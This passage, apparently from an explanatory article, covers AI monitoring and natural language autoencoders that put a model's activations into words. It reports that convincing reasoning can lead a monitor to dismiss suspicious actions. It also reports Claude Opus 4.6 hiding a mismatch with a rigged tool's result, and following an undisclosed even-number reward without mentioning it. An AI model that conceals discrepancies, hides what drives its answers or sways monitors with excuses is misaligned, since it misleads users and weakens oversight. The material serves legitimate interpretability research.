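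This result conflicts with OpenAI's finding that chains of thought greatly improve monitoring, but both can be right. Reasoning helps a monitor when it contains a confession, but a good excuse may lead the monitor to dismiss a suspicious action. A sensible precaution is to have the monitor judge the actions alone, then judge them again with the reasoning, and to keep any alarm from either stage. Combining the monitor's two sets of judgements this way would have missed at most 19% of the violations in those logs, though probably with more false alarms.

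A person reviewing an agent's work can take the same precaution by checking the agent's actions before reading its explanation. A test with a model as the monitor can't measure how much a good excuse sways human reviewers.

### Putting activations into words

Developers can also look for an answer's causes in the activations. Researchers have to suspect a factor before they can look for it with a probe, because a probe finds only the information it was trained to detect. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method developed at Anthropic that can point to factors nobody had thought of.

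A natural language autoencoder consists of two models, both adapted from the model under study. One takes the activations at a single token and describes them in English. The other sees only that description and tries to rebuild the original activations. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, which the researchers score as follows:

score = 1 − (average of |h − h′|²) / (average of |h − m|²)

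Here h is the original list of activations, h′ is its reconstruction, and m is the average over many texts. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The trained autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8, so the descriptions carry much but not all of the information in the activations.

In one clear example of a settled answer, the researchers rigged a code tool to return 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491. A user gave Claude Opus 4.6 the problem and asked it to use the tool. The model answered 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, so the user would naturally, but wrongly, assume that the tool had produced that figure.

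The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on that result. The researchers checked this with the kind of influence diagram that Anthropic had used to trace Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and the early result influenced the final answer more than the tool's output did. The descriptions also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers therefore interpret them as a sign that the model registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive.

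They needed the second method because an autoencoder's description is also written by a language model and can be plausible but wrong. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't require every claim in the description to be true. Given a text about Korean historical records, the autoencoder named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. The rate of false claims like this stayed about the same throughout training, even as the reconstruction improved.

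Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme of a text were right more often than claims about specific details. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim tended to harm the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

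All of these comparisons concern claims about the input, which the researchers could check by reading it. They don't show how often the descriptions are wrong about the model's computation, which is what someone investigating a rationalisation wants to know. Researchers have to intervene to find that out.

In one such test, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, while the system's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward did appear in the autoencoder's descriptions of its activations. The researchers edited the descriptions to say that the formula penalised even numbers, converted both versions back into activations, and used the difference between the two to steer the model at a single token of the instructions. The model then gave odd numbers more often than when they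 steered it in a random direction, which suggests that the original descriptions reflected something the model was using. A similar edit to the planned rhyme in a poem worked only about half the time.

The researchers reached the same conclusion about the reward with a simpler check. When they removed the formula from the instructions, the model always gave an odd number. The autoencoder's main advantage is that it can help researchers find a factor to remove when they don't already suspect one. Anthropic's researchers have released their code and trained autoencoders for several open models, but a bank or hospital that uses a closed model can't access its activations. It can still change the postcode, or delete the doctor's remark, and ask the model again.
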